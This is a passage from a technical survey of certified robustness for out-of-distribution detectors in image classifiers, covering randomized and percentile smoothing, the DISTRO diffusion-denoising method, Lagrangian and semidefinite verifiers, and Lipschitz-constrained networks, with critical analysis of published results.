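Certificates for labels can use a binomial confidence interval because the classifier either assigns a noisy copy to a given class or does not. The number of copies assigned to that class therefore has a binomial distribution, whose only unknown is the true share. Scores can have many distributions with the same average, so the binomial formula does not apply to them. Hoeffding's inequality holds for all of these distributions, provided the scores stay between 0 and 1.

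This generality makes the ceiling loose for low scores. Adding the margin raises a sample average of 0.01 to 0.029, which doubles the ceiling from 0.07 to 0.14. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.01 cannot vary much, so the standard error of their average over 10,000 copies is at most 0.001. An interval that also used the observed spread would be tighter for such scores.

The failure probability α applies to each image separately. In a test set of 10,000 outliers with α = 0.001, up to ten certificates may fail on average, so an AUC calculated from them is not strictly guaranteed. Setting α to one ten-millionth makes all 10,000 certificates hold simultaneously with probability at least 99.9%, and raises the ceiling in the example only from 0.52 to 0.54.

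### Scores with no upper limit

The energy score, an alternative to confidence, is the logarithm of Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)), which has no upper limit. Smoothing it by averaging over noisy copies of the input therefore puts no upper bound on the score an attacker can reach, because a few copies with very large scores could raise the average by any amount.

Chiang and colleagues solve this problem by using a percentile in place of the average. They developed the method for object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture, and used it to limit how far the sides of a box can move. If h_p(x) is the p-th percentile of the scores of the noisy copies of x, with p written as a fraction, their result is

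h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_q(x), where q = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ ).

With σ = 0.12 and ε = 0.10 again, p = 0.5 gives q ≈ 0.80, so the median score at any point in the ball is at most the 80th percentile of the scores at x.

The proof replaces each noisy copy's score with 1 if the score is at most v and 0 otherwise, where v is the 80th percentile at x. The average of these values around x is 0.80. By the lower-bound version of the bound on averages, their average around x + δ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.80) − 0.83), or about one half. If at least half of the scores around x + δ are at most v, their median is also at most v.

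This ceiling depends on how closely the scores cluster around the median, and values beyond the 80th percentile do not affect it. Chiang and colleagues give the example of noisy scores that follow a standard normal distribution. Averaging gives no ceiling for these scores, but their median can change by at most ε/σ, which is 0.83 here.

Sampling is also simpler, because each noisy copy scores either below or above the true 80th percentile, so the binomial distribution applies again. With 10,000 copies sorted by score, roughly the 8,100th lies above the true 80th percentile with probability 99.9%, so its score can serve as the ceiling.

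Percentile smoothing can also certify percentiles other than the median. If the detection score is the 20th percentile, the ceiling falls to about the median at x. But in-distribution images would also get lower scores, so whether this helps depends on how much their scores vary under noise.

### Using the spread of the scores

For a bounded score, a certificate can benefit from using the distribution of the scores as well as their average. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) do this for class confidences in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*. They object that voting treats a noisy copy labelled with 51% confidence the same as one labelled with 99%. Averaging the confidences restores some of this information, but a bound based only on the average doesn't use their distribution.

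Their method splits the score into levels s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ, with sₙ₊₁ = 1. Let pⱼ be an upper estimate of the share of noisy copies of x that score at least sⱼ. Then

H(x + δ) ≤ s₁ + Σⱼ (sⱼ₊₁ − sⱼ) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) + ε/σ ).

The average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve that gives, for each level s, the share of noisy copies scoring at least s. Each share is an average of votes, so the earlier bound applies to it. Adding up the bounded strips under the curve then bounds the whole area. Kumar and colleagues prove that this bound is tight for the information it uses. In the worst case, the score rises in steps along the direction of the attack.

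The following calculation applies the method to three invented outliers, all with an average score of 0.20 and the same σ and ε as before. The last column uses 10,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001.

| Scores of the noisy copies | Ceiling from the average alone | Ceiling from the distribution | With sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Half 0.10, half 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
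| One fifth 1, the rest 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The last outlier gains nothing because it already has the worst possible distribution. The first two gain a great deal, but sampling error reduces the gain. Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in all the shares at once. With 10,000 samples, each share may be off by up to 0.0195, so about 2% of the noisy copies could score 1 without any appearing in the sample, and the certificate has to allow for them.

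In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the distribution of scores under noise gave significantly better certificates than using only their average. These experiments tested only the lower bound, which shows that a classifier remains confident in its label. Certified outlier detection requires the upper bound, which Kumar and colleagues prove but do not test. For the upper bound, the gain should be large for detectors that give an outlier similar scores under most noise, and small for those that are occasionally very confident.

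### A test on Dirichlet models

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, applied smoothing to outlier detection by turning the score into votes. An ordinary classifier outputs one set of class probabilities, while the Dirichlet-based models they studied output a distribution over such sets. This distribution should be narrow for in-distribution images and wide for outliers, and the detector measures its width by differential entropy.

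These detectors are as fragile as the others. Kopetzki and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and house numbers as outliers, then attacked the outliers with a budget of 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve (a different measure of separation from the AUC) fell from 81.8% to 23.3% for PostNet, one of the four models they tested.

The certificates use an entropy threshold for each model, chosen to sort validation images as accurately as possible. The threshold labels each noisy copy of an image "in" or "out", and the smoothed detector returns the majority label. If a share q < 1/2 of an outlier's noisy copies are labelled "in", the smoothed detector provably still rejects the outlier after any perturbation within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(1 − q). For q = 0.20 and σ = 0.12, the radius is 0.10, which matches the earlier example, where the ceiling reached 0.50 at that distance.

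The table gives the percentage of images that the smoothed detectors certify correctly, and the mean radius for the outliers. For training with noise, Kopetzki and colleagues added noisy images to the training data.

| Model and training | σ | CIFAR-10 certified "in" | House numbers certified "out" | Mean radius, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet, ordinary | 0.1 | 83.2 | 3.7 | 0.10 |
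| EvNet, ordinary | 0.1 | 53.2 | 54.9 | 0.11 |
| PostNet, ordinary | 0.1 | 23.6 | 99.3 | 0.23 |
| PostNet, ordinary | 0.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.37 |
| PostNet, with noise | 0.1 | 63.3 | 93.4 | 0.26 |
| PostNet, with noise | 0.5 | 65.3 | 73.2 | 0.63 |

PostNet's perfect result at σ = 0.5 does not show that it can distinguish outliers from in-distribution images. Because the model was trained without noise, it classifies every noisy image as an outlier, including all the CIFAR-10 images, so it certifies every house-number image at a large radius. A certified rejection rate therefore means little without the acceptance rate for in-distribution images at the same threshold.

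Some certificates are also for the wrong answer. At σ = 0.1, the ordinarily trained PostNet certified 74.9% of images as the wrong type. These must be mostly CIFAR-10 images, since it certified nearly all the house numbers correctly. Kopetzki and colleagues consider such cases worse than adversarial examples, because the detector's mistake is provably stable.

With every training method they tried, they found no setting where certification worked equally well for both kinds of image. The thresholds may be part of the reason, because the balance between "in" and "out" changes sharply with σ, as it would if a threshold chosen on clean images did not suit noisy ones. In the version published a year later, Kopetzki and colleagues (2021) use median smoothing and report that it significantly increases robustness, whereas adversarial training has only a minor effect.

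### The conditions on the certificate

The ceiling applies only to the smoothed score H. The original score h may still jump to 1 right next to an outlier, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed detector, which means running the network on many noisy copies of every input. The threshold must also be set from smoothed scores, because noise usually lowers confidence on in-distribution images. A threshold that accepts 95% of them without smoothing would then reject more than 5% with it.

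A deployed detector also cannot compute H exactly. It compares a fresh estimate with the threshold, and this estimate may be too high even when H is below its ceiling. In the example with 10,000 samples, the ceiling on H is 0.52. The threshold must be at least 0.54 to leave room for a second margin of 0.019, which makes it very unlikely that the estimate exceeds the threshold. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a new estimate each time, so the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold grows with each submission.

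The proof also assumes that pixels and noise are exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a simple classifier for which this rounding causes standard smoothing to give false certificates.

Rounding can invalidate the proof. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits. Adding noise can turn a pixel value of 0 into 0.00123, but it cannot do the same to a pixel value of 0.1, for which the nearest results are 0.1 − 0.0988 = 0.0012 and 0.1 − 0.0987 = 0.0013. A function that checks the last digits can therefore sometimes tell which pixel value the noisy value came from. The proof relies on a formula for how much the two distributions of noisy values overlap, and for such a function they overlap less than the formula gives.

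An ordinary trained network is unlikely to depend on the last digits of its inputs, so this is more a gap in the proof than a practical method of attack, but it matters to anyone who needs the certificate to hold for every possible network. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* proposes a sound version of the method and compares its certificates with the old ones. It also describes a function that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards. Sampling would wrongly certify this function as a constant 0, so the certificate also requires the detector to behave the same way on every call.

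### How much noise a detector can tolerate

The ceiling depends on ε only through the ratio ε/σ, so doubling σ would double the radius if H(x) stayed the same. But H(x) changes, because more noise also hides the features that distinguish a dog from a chimpanzee.

ROSS, a detector by Stoica and colleagues, illustrates the trade-off, although they tested it only with attacks. It scores 25 noisy copies of an image and takes the median. If the median is high enough for a plausible in-distribution image, ROSS adds a bonus that grows as the scores become more stable. The table gives its AUC (%) for CIFAR-10, averaged over six outlier sets, before and after an attack that changes each pixel by up to 8/255 to raise the outliers' scores.

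| Noise σ | AUC without attack | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 50.5 |

At σ = 0.25, the attack can do little further damage because the detector barely separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution images even when they are unaltered. Stoica and colleagues use σ = 0.1. Their attacks target the original score, and they report that an attack aimed at ROSS was weaker.

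Median smoothing could in principle certify part of this detector, but only against tiny changes. With 25 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, the highest score is an upper bound on the median within an ℓ2 distance of 0.07. This assumes that σ is measured on the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale. Even the smallest attack that Stoica and colleagues test, 2/255 per pixel, can move a CIFAR image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.43. The stability bonus would need its own bound, because an attacker might find an image whose scores are more stable.

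Larger values of σ become usable if a denoiser removes the noise before the image reaches the network. The certificate still holds, because the denoiser and the network together are another function h. Chiang and colleagues did this for an object detector with σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36. Adding the denoiser raised the detector's average precision, a measure that combines missed objects and false detections, from 9.5% to 32.0%, and its certified average precision from 0.4% to 4.2%. The original detector's average precision without noise was 48.7%.

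These guarantees are still weak, but an attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects it found by only 1.1%, so Chiang and colleagues conclude that their bound is probably quite loose. The attack was fairly light, however, with 20 steps and five noisy copies to estimate each gradient. A stronger one might reduce the share further and narrow the gap between the bound and the measured result. The denoiser was a convolutional network trained for a single noise level, while DISTRO, a later outlier detector, uses a diffusion model.

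## Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser (DISTRO) and what its certificate covers

DISTRO (diffusion denoised smoothing for robust out-of-distribution detection) puts a diffusion denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier so the classifier can tolerate the noise smoothing requires. Nicola Franco and four colleagues present it in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, which also gives a theorem for certifying any classifier's detection score. DISTRO inherits a sound ℓ∞ certificate from ProoD. The theorem is correct, but the ℓ2 detection figures based on it do not measure resistance to an attack.

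### The pipeline

DISTRO scores an image x in five steps:

1. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to x.
2. A diffusion model removes the noise in a single step.
3. A classifier trained with outlier exposure computes the class probabilities p(y|x, i) from the cleaned image.
4. ProoD's discriminator computes p(i|x) from the original image, without noise.
5. ProoD's mixture combines the two, and its largest class probability is the detection score.

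A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to undo noise. In training, it sees mixtures of the form

xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · noise,

where αₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. To serve as a denoiser, the model needs the t that matches the noise actually present. Dividing xₜ by √αₜ gives x plus noise of variance (1 − αₜ)/αₜ, so DISTRO chooses the t for which this variance is σ² and multiplies the noisy image by √αₜ before denoising it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already used this recipe, diffusion denoised smoothing (DDS), to certify class labels.

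A diffusion model can also denoise in many small steps, but it then fills in missing details and can change what the picture shows. This would be especially harmful for outlier detection, since a model trained on CIFAR-10 might turn a blurred chimpanzee into a dog. Franco and colleagues report that denoising in a single step does not add content in this way.

DISTRO needs no new training for CIFAR-10. It combines a public 50-million-parameter diffusion model with the classifier and discriminator that Meinke and colleagues published for ProoD.

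### Which part supplies which guarantee

The discriminator supplies the ℓ∞ certificate. ProoD's upper bound on an outlier's confidence is calculated as if the classifier were completely certain, so it holds for any classifier output and any draw of the noise. For the same reason, putting a denoiser in front of the classifier cannot improve the bound. On CIFAR-10, DISTRO has an ℓ∞ GAUC of 59.53%, compared with 59.56% for ProoD. Both have the same upper bounds, so the 0.03-point drop must come from slightly lower confidence on denoised in-distribution images. DISTRO also keeps ProoD's low confidence on images scaled up without limit.

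The denoiser and the classifier supply the ℓ2 certificate, but it covers only their average output over many noisy copies of the input. The pipeline above uses one copy, so its score has no ℓ2 certificate. Franco and colleagues average over 10,000 copies for their ℓ2 results but appear to use single copies for their clean and attacked results, which would mean that the columns of their results table describe two different detectors.

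The two certificates could work together, although the paper does not combine them. Suppose interval bounds limit p(i|x) to 0.83 around an outlier, and smoothing limits the classifier's average confidence to 0.50. With ten classes, the mixture's confidence is then at most 0.83 × 0.50 + 0.17 × 0.1 ≈ 0.43 for every perturbation within both balls. The discriminator's certificate alone gives a bound of 0.85.

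### The theorem

Let p be the highest class probability at x after averaging over the noise. Theorem 3.1 in the published workshop version states that if p > 1/2, then

confidence(x + δ) ≤ p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)

for every change δ with an ℓ2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p), where "confidence" means the smoothed confidence.

The proof uses the linear bound from the previous section, which limits the slope of a smoothed score to at most √(2/π)/σ. A smoothed classifier provably keeps its label within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Multiplying the maximum slope by this radius cancels σ and gives the second term of the ceiling.

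The table evaluates the theorem for σ = 0.12 and compares it with the general smoothing bound, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ), at the same radius.

| Smoothed confidence p | Radius | Ceiling from the theorem | Ceiling from the general bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | none | none | none |
| 0.51 | 0.003 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | 0.049 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.063 | 1.12 | 0.85 |
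| 0.90 | 0.154 | 1.92 | 0.99 |

The theorem's upper bound on confidence is informative only when it is below 1, the maximum possible confidence. This requires p to be between 0.50 and about 0.66, so at σ = 0.12 the radius is at most 0.05.

A good detector gives most outliers a low score, and the theorem excludes these outliers. For example, when p = 0.20, σΦ⁻¹(p) is negative, so the theorem covers no change. Franco and colleagues write that Lipschitz continuity (a limit on the slope) does not hold for images without a certificate, so they cannot bound the scores of those images. This contradicts their own proof, which derives the limit from probabilities lying between 0 and 1, as they do for every image.

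The condition p > 1/2 is necessary only because the theorem's radius comes from the label certificate. If the radius is fixed in advance, the condition is unnecessary, as in the previous section's example of an outlier with a smoothed score of 0.20.

### What the ℓ2 figure measures

To compute an ℓ2 version of the GAUC, Franco and colleagues give every image v, in-distribution or not, the score

s(v) = p(v) + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p(v)) if p(v) > 1/2, and s(v) = 0 otherwise.

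They then report the AUC of these scores, P[ s(x) > s(z) ] for a random in-distribution image x and a random outlier z.

A real guaranteed AUC compares the actual scores of in-distribution images with certified ceilings for the outliers, all at one radius. The ℓ2 figure departs from this in three ways, so it is not a lower bound on the worst-case AUC:

- An outlier with p ≤ 1/2 gets a score of 0. This is lower than its score before any attack, because confidence is never below 1/K.
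- In-distribution images get their ceilings instead of their actual scores, which makes them look better than they are.
- The radius depends on p, so each outlier has a ball of a different size, and many have none.

A further consequence follows from the definition of s, although the paper does not mention it. Since s rises with p, a certified in-distribution image has a higher s than a certified outlier exactly when it has a higher p. It also has a higher s than every uncertified outlier. Apart from any credit for ties, therefore,

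ℓ2 GAUC = P[ p(x) > 1/2 and p(x) > p(z) ].

This formula contains no perturbation, so it gives the smoothed detector's AUC on unaltered images, with all scores up to 1/2 treated as equal. Using p itself instead of the theorem's upper bound would give the same result, so the theorem has no effect on the reported value.

A small example with σ = 0.12 shows how misleading the figure can be. The last column gives the dogs' actual scores and the general bound for the outliers, which are the values to compare for a real guarantee at radius 0.10.

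| Image | p | Score s in the ℓ2 evaluation | Value for a guarantee at radius 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A | 0.90 | 1.92 | 0.90 |
| Dog B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Outlier C | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Outlier D | 0.40 | 0 | 0.72 |

Both dogs have higher values of s than both outliers, so the ℓ2 GAUC is 1.00. But an attacker might raise both outliers above dog B, so the guaranteed AUC at radius 0.10 is 0.50. The general bound is the best that p alone allows, so a better guarantee would require more information about the detector.

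Franco and colleagues say they score both kinds of image the same way to make the comparison fair. That would make sense if an attacker could change both, but the worst-case AUC is designed for an attacker who changes only the outliers. They also warn that their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ figures are not directly comparable, because the ℓ∞ figure uses bounds only for outliers and has a fixed radius of 0.01, while the ℓ2 figure accepts any positive radius.

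In a footnote, they suggest solving the problem by requiring a radius of at least √d · ε, where d is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR images and ε = 0.01, this is 0.55. No image could meet that requirement in their setup, because even if all 10,000 noisy copies had the same label, the lower bound on p at a failure probability of 0.001 would be 0.9993, which gives a radius of only 0.38.

A plot in the paper shows that the distribution of s for DISTRO peaks near zero for outliers. The outliers in this peak must lack a certificate, because any certified value of s exceeds 0.5. Franco and colleagues nevertheless take the peak as a sign that certifying the detection of outliers becomes more feasible.

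It is also unclear whether p is an average confidence. The paper estimates p with a binomial test, which is suited to counting labels. If p is the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, an outlier that the network always labels "dog" with 15% confidence has a p close to 1. The evaluation would then ignore the low confidence that outlier exposure is meant to produce.

### Results on CIFAR-10

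The table gives Franco and colleagues' results in percent, averaged over eight sets of outliers, two of which are random noise. The ℓ∞ radius is 0.01. Certified accuracy refers to the labels of in-distribution images. Both it and the ℓ2 figure use σ = 0.12.

| Detector | Accuracy | Clean AUC | ℓ2 "GAUC" | ℓ∞ GAUC | ℓ∞ AAUC | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 95.53 | 98.78 | 46.88 | 0.00 | 37.91 | 31.48 |
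| ACET | 91.48 | 97.24 | 60.21 | 0.00 | 93.01 | 57.13 |
| ATOM | 92.33 | 98.82 | 97.15 | 0.00 | 44.65 | 0.00 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 90.13 | 93.12 | 36.45 | 57.52 | 78.11 | 17.33 |
| ProoD | 95.46 | 98.72 | 52.36 | 59.56 | 64.22 | 33.92 |
| DISTRO | 95.47 | 98.72 | 88.97 | 59.53 | 83.24 | 82.77 |

The denoiser clearly helps the network handle noise. The ℓ2 figure rises from 52.36% for ProoD to 88.97% for DISTRO, so the smoothed score separates unaltered images much better. A proper certificate at a fixed radius could build on this, but the paper does not compute one.

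Certified accuracy rises from 33.92% to 82.77%. DDS with an outlier exposure classifier and no discriminator reaches 82.26%, so almost all the gain comes from the denoiser. These label certificates are sound, but some are very weak because any positive radius counts. For example, p = 0.51 gives a radius of 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in a single pixel value.

ATOM's results are another reason for caution. It has the highest ℓ2 figure, 97.15%, but a certified accuracy of 0.00% at the same noise level. Franco and colleagues explain the zero by noting that any slight perturbation activates ATOM's outlier class. If the smoothed detector treats every in-distribution image as an outlier, it is hard to see how it could separate those images from actual outliers almost perfectly.

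The abstract reports an average improvement of about 13% on CIFAR-10, which is the difference between DISTRO's average over thirteen measures, 77.08, and ProoD's, 64.09. These averages include both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ measures, despite the warning against comparing them. Without the three ℓ2 measures, the difference falls to 7.4 points. Nearly all of it comes from measures based on attacks, and the certificates contribute practically nothing to the improvement.

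### A more robust detector or a weaker attack

DISTRO's AAUC of 83.24%, compared with ProoD's 64.22%, could mean that the denoiser removes much of the adversarial perturbation. It could also mean that the random noise interfered with the attack's search for a perturbation. Gradient attacks change the image in the direction that raises the score, and that direction varies from one noisy copy to the next, so an attack may fail to find an image that raises the score for most copies.

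Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the variance from diffusion makes standard attacks on labels "much less effective". They also run AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, in a mode designed for randomised networks, and they report the lower result each time. DISTRO's accuracy is 73.34% at 2/255 and 27.14% at 8/255, compared with 2.69% and 0.00% for ProoD. This suggests that some of DISTRO's robustness is real.

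For outliers, the paper uses the attack settings of Meinke and colleagues, who designed them for a detector without random noise. The attack combines two gradient attacks, Auto-PGD and another run from several starting points, with 5,000 queries of Square Attack, which needs no gradients. The paper doesn't mention averaging over noise in this attack. It reports that results hardly vary between runs, which would suggest that randomness is a minor obstacle. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the variance makes attacks much weaker.

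The noise level is also uncertain. The paper sets σ = √d · ε for the ℓ∞ tests, which gives σ = 0.55 at ε = 0.01. DISTRO's clean accuracy of 95.47% cannot come from noise that strong, because its certified accuracy is only 65.63% at σ = 0.25. Either the tests did not follow the formula or the columns use different noise levels. If attacked outliers received more noise than in-distribution images, the noise alone could lower the outliers' scores and raise the AAUC.

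The certificate cannot settle the question, because DISTRO's average worst-case AUC could be anywhere between 59.53% and 83.24%. ProoD's lies between 59.56% and 64.22%. A better test would be an attack that averages the gradient over many noisy copies and computes it through the denoiser.

The advantage also shrinks in a second experiment, in which Franco and colleagues retrained all the methods with the same ResNet18 architecture and used the same 50,000 images from OpenImages for every method that needs training outliers.

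| Classifier | Detector | ℓ∞ GAUC | ℓ∞ AAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 63.44 | 64.61 |
| | DISTRO | 59.86 | 71.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 37.68 | 49.16 |
| | DISTRO | 29.71 | 51.89 |

On CIFAR-10, DISTRO's lead in AAUC falls from 19 points to 7. Its guaranteed AUC is now 3.6 points lower than ProoD's, and 8 points lower on CIFAR-100. Franco and colleagues suggest that training the classifier together with the denoiser could remove such losses, but did not test this.

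### An impossible result

The retrained ATOM detector for CIFAR-10 has an ℓ∞ GAUC of 97.63% and an AAUC of 62.79%. These figures cannot both be right, because the GAUC can never exceed the AAUC.

The false positive rates show the same contradiction. The guaranteed rate is 0.00%, which would mean that no outlier can pass the threshold under any change within the ball. But the detector accepts 8.7% of the outliers before any attack and 51.56% after one.

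The guaranteed values are almost certainly wrong, because a successful attack is direct evidence and nothing in ATOM's training tightens its bounds. The pre-trained ATOM model has an ℓ∞ GAUC of 0.00%, as do all the other networks trained without certified bounds. The error might come from a numerical failure when the bounds become very large, or from mishandling ATOM's extra outlier class. The published workshop version repeats the row unchanged.

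## Tighter verifiers and Lipschitz-constrained networks

Interval arithmetic gives no useful bounds for detectors such as ACET, and smoothing certifies an averaged score instead of the network's own output. A stronger verifier can sometimes prove a useful bound for an unmodified network, but it needs more computation per image. A network can also be designed so that its score cannot change faster than its input, in which case adding the perturbation radius to the score gives a certified upper bound.

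### Making the layers agree

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Probabilistic Specifications with Functional Lagrangians*, verify that no class probability exceeds a chosen maximum anywhere in an outlier's ball. They compute an upper bound on each class probability, and the largest of these bounds is the certificate u(z).

Their method treats the values xₘ at each layer m as separate variables that need not match what the previous layer would produce. Each variable must stay within limits computed beforehand, and a price θₘ applies to any mismatch. If hₘ is the function that layer m computes and x_L are the logits, the method maximises

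pₖ(x_L) + Σₘ θₘ · ( hₘ(xₘ₋₁) − xₘ ).

For any real image in the ball, the layers match, so every bracket is zero and the expression equals the true probability. The maximum over all combinations, matching or not, is therefore at least the true maximum for any choice of Lagrange multipliers. Gradient descent searches for multipliers that make this upper bound as low as possible, and it can stop at any time because every choice gives a valid bound. The maximisation is manageable because it splits into a separate problem for each layer.

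The small network from the section on interval arithmetic shows why this helps. Its logit difference is 2·ReLU(a₁) + 2·ReLU(a₃), with a₁ = x₁ − x₂ and a₃ = x₂ − x₁. Interval arithmetic sets both a₁ and a₃ to 0.2, although one is always the negative of the other. With the same price θ on both, the expression to maximise is

2·ReLU(a₁) + 2·ReLU(a₃) + θ(x₁ − x₂ − a₁) + θ(x₂ − x₁ − a₃).

The inputs cancel, leaving 2·ReLU(a) − θa for each of the two neurons, with a between −0.2 and 0.2. For θ between 0 and 2, the maximum of this term is the larger of 0.4 − 0.2θ and 0.2θ.

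| Price θ | Bound on f₁ − f₂ | Ceiling on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

A Lagrange multiplier of 0 gives the interval bound, and a multiplier of 1 gives the true maximum. Linear multipliers like these rarely give an exact bound for larger networks. Berrada and colleagues prove that replacing them with suitable nonlinear functions always makes the bound exact. But the ideal function for a layer is the rest of the network, from that layer to the final probability, so computing the exact bound is as hard as the original problem. For outliers, they used linear multipliers at nearly every layer and a nonlinear one only for random input noise.

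The final softmax has to be handled separately. An exact solution must consider each logit at its lower limit, at its upper limit and in between, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases for ten classes. Berrada and colleagues also derive an upper bound that takes less computation. They divide the range of possible probabilities into slices and solve one convex problem per slice.

### Certifying networks as they are

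Berrada and colleagues tested the method on the first 1,000 outliers of each test set. Their baseline inserts limits on the neurons into Bitterwolf and colleagues' formula for the confidence ceiling. The Lagrangian method starts from the same limits, which come from a linear-programming method and are usually much tighter than those from interval arithmetic. The table gives AUCs in percent.

| In-distribution and outliers | ε | GAUC, baseline | GAUC, Lagrangian | AAUC |
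|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten letters | 0.01 | 65 | 79 | 91 |
| MNIST, handwritten letters | 0.03 | 10 | 15 | 86 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 65 | 86 | 95 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1 | 8 | 81 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 1/255 | 30 | 40 | 75 |

These guarantees hold for networks trained without regard to certification. Much of the improvement over interval arithmetic probably comes from the tighter limits on the neurons, since the baseline already reaches 65% in two of the five tests. Network size may also matter, as the MNIST network whose layers Berrada and colleagues list has only two convolutional layers.

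The paper is inconsistent about how these networks were trained. The results section names ACET, but the task description names CEDA, a method from the same paper as ACET that does not attack the training images. If the networks were trained with CEDA, the table does not show what a stronger verifier can prove about a network trained to resist attacks.

The guarantees weaken quickly as the ball grows. On house numbers, tripling the radius lowers the GAUC from 86% to 8%, while the AUC under attack falls only from 95% to 81%. Meinke and colleagues judge GOOD's guarantees to be significantly better, and the results support that judgment. At a radius of 0.03, GOOD₁₀₀ has a GAUC of 97.3% for house numbers against CIFAR-100. The outliers differ slightly from those in the table, but that cannot plausibly explain a gap of 89 points. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution and house numbers as outliers,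 the retrained GOOD₈₀ has a GAUC of 43.4% at a radius of 0.01, slightly higher than the GAUC the verifier proves at about 0.004.

The Lagrangian method took just under six minutes per problem on average. At that rate, verifying 1,000 outliers would take about 100 hours of computation, or ten times as much if each problem covers only one class. However, a slow verifier does not slow down the deployed detector, because verification does not change the network.

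The method also applies to networks with random weights, whose detection score is an average over the randomness. For a Bayesian network trained on MNIST, with letters as outliers and a radius of 0.03, it raised the GAUC from 46% to 54%. For a network with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, its GAUC at a radius of 0.01 was 28%, compared with 44% for the baseline. Both ceilings are valid, so one can compute both and keep the lower one for each image.

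The attacks in these tests may have been weak. The Bayesian network's AAUC rises from 87% at a radius of 0.01 to 89% at 0.03. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so the AAUC could not have risen under a perfect attack.

*Make Sure You're Unsure*, a later version of Berrada and colleagues' paper, certifies CIFAR-10 networks with four convolutional layers and dropout, using CIFAR-100 as outliers. The radius is 0.001, a tenth of GOOD's. The largest network has a GAUC of 28.6% and an AAUC of 67.4%. The median time per image was about 2.4 hours, nearly all of it spent computing bounds for the neurons. The Lagrangian step added only 42 seconds.

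### A tighter relaxation

Linear methods treat each ReLU largely on its own, which limits how tight their bounds can be. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, also use products of neuron values. The equation y = ReLU(a) is equivalent to three conditions: y ≥ 0, y ≥ a and y(y − a) ≤ 0. Their method replaces products such as ya with the entries of a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. The eigenvalue condition links the neurons and rules out many combinations of values that linear methods allow.

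A tighter verifier can certify far more images than linear programming. For a convolutional MNIST network trained on attacked images, it raises the share of test images with a certified label at radius 0.1 from 0.4% to 87.8%. This is close to the 95.2% that are still labelled correctly under attack. For a CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, the certified share rises from 5.8% to 39.6%, compared with 53.0% labelled correctly under attack.

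Berrada and colleagues compared the two approaches by certifying the labels of a small MNIST network. Linear multipliers certified 72% of the images, quadratic multipliers 79% and the semidefinite method 88%. The semidefinite method was also about 25 times faster than linear multipliers, but it still needs up to three hours per problem on a convolutional network. Dathathri and colleagues report that its bounds loosen as networks grow.

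They tested the method on class labels and an image generator, but not on outliers. The method might considerably improve the guaranteed AUCs in the table above, but neither paper tests this. It could do little for ProoD, whose guaranteed and adversarial AUCs differ by at most 1.4 points, as Meinke and colleagues point out.

### A score with a speed limit

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the distance between two inputs. For such a detection score f, and any change δ with an ℓ2 length of at most ε,

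f(z + δ) ≤ f(z) + ε.

If an outlier scores −0.4 and the threshold is 0, no ℓ2 change shorter than 0.4 can get it accepted, because a change of length ε raises the score to at most −0.4 + ε. One pass through the network gives the certificate for every radius, without sampling.

A Lipschitz-constrained network has a bounded Lipschitz constant by design. Smoothing gives a score a similar property, because its upper bound on the averaged score H is equivalent to σΦ⁻¹(H) being 1-Lipschitz.

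*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) builds such a detector from orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve distances. The activation function sorts the neurons' values within groups. Sorting never moves two sets of values further apart, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. A ReLU would also satisfy the limit, but it sets negative values to zero, which can make the score less sensitive than the limit allows.

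They train the score to approximate a signed distance. This is the distance from an input to the edge of the region that contains the in-distribution data, with a plus sign inside the region and a minus sign outside. For an input x with label y, which is 1 for in-distribution inputs and −1 for outliers, the loss is

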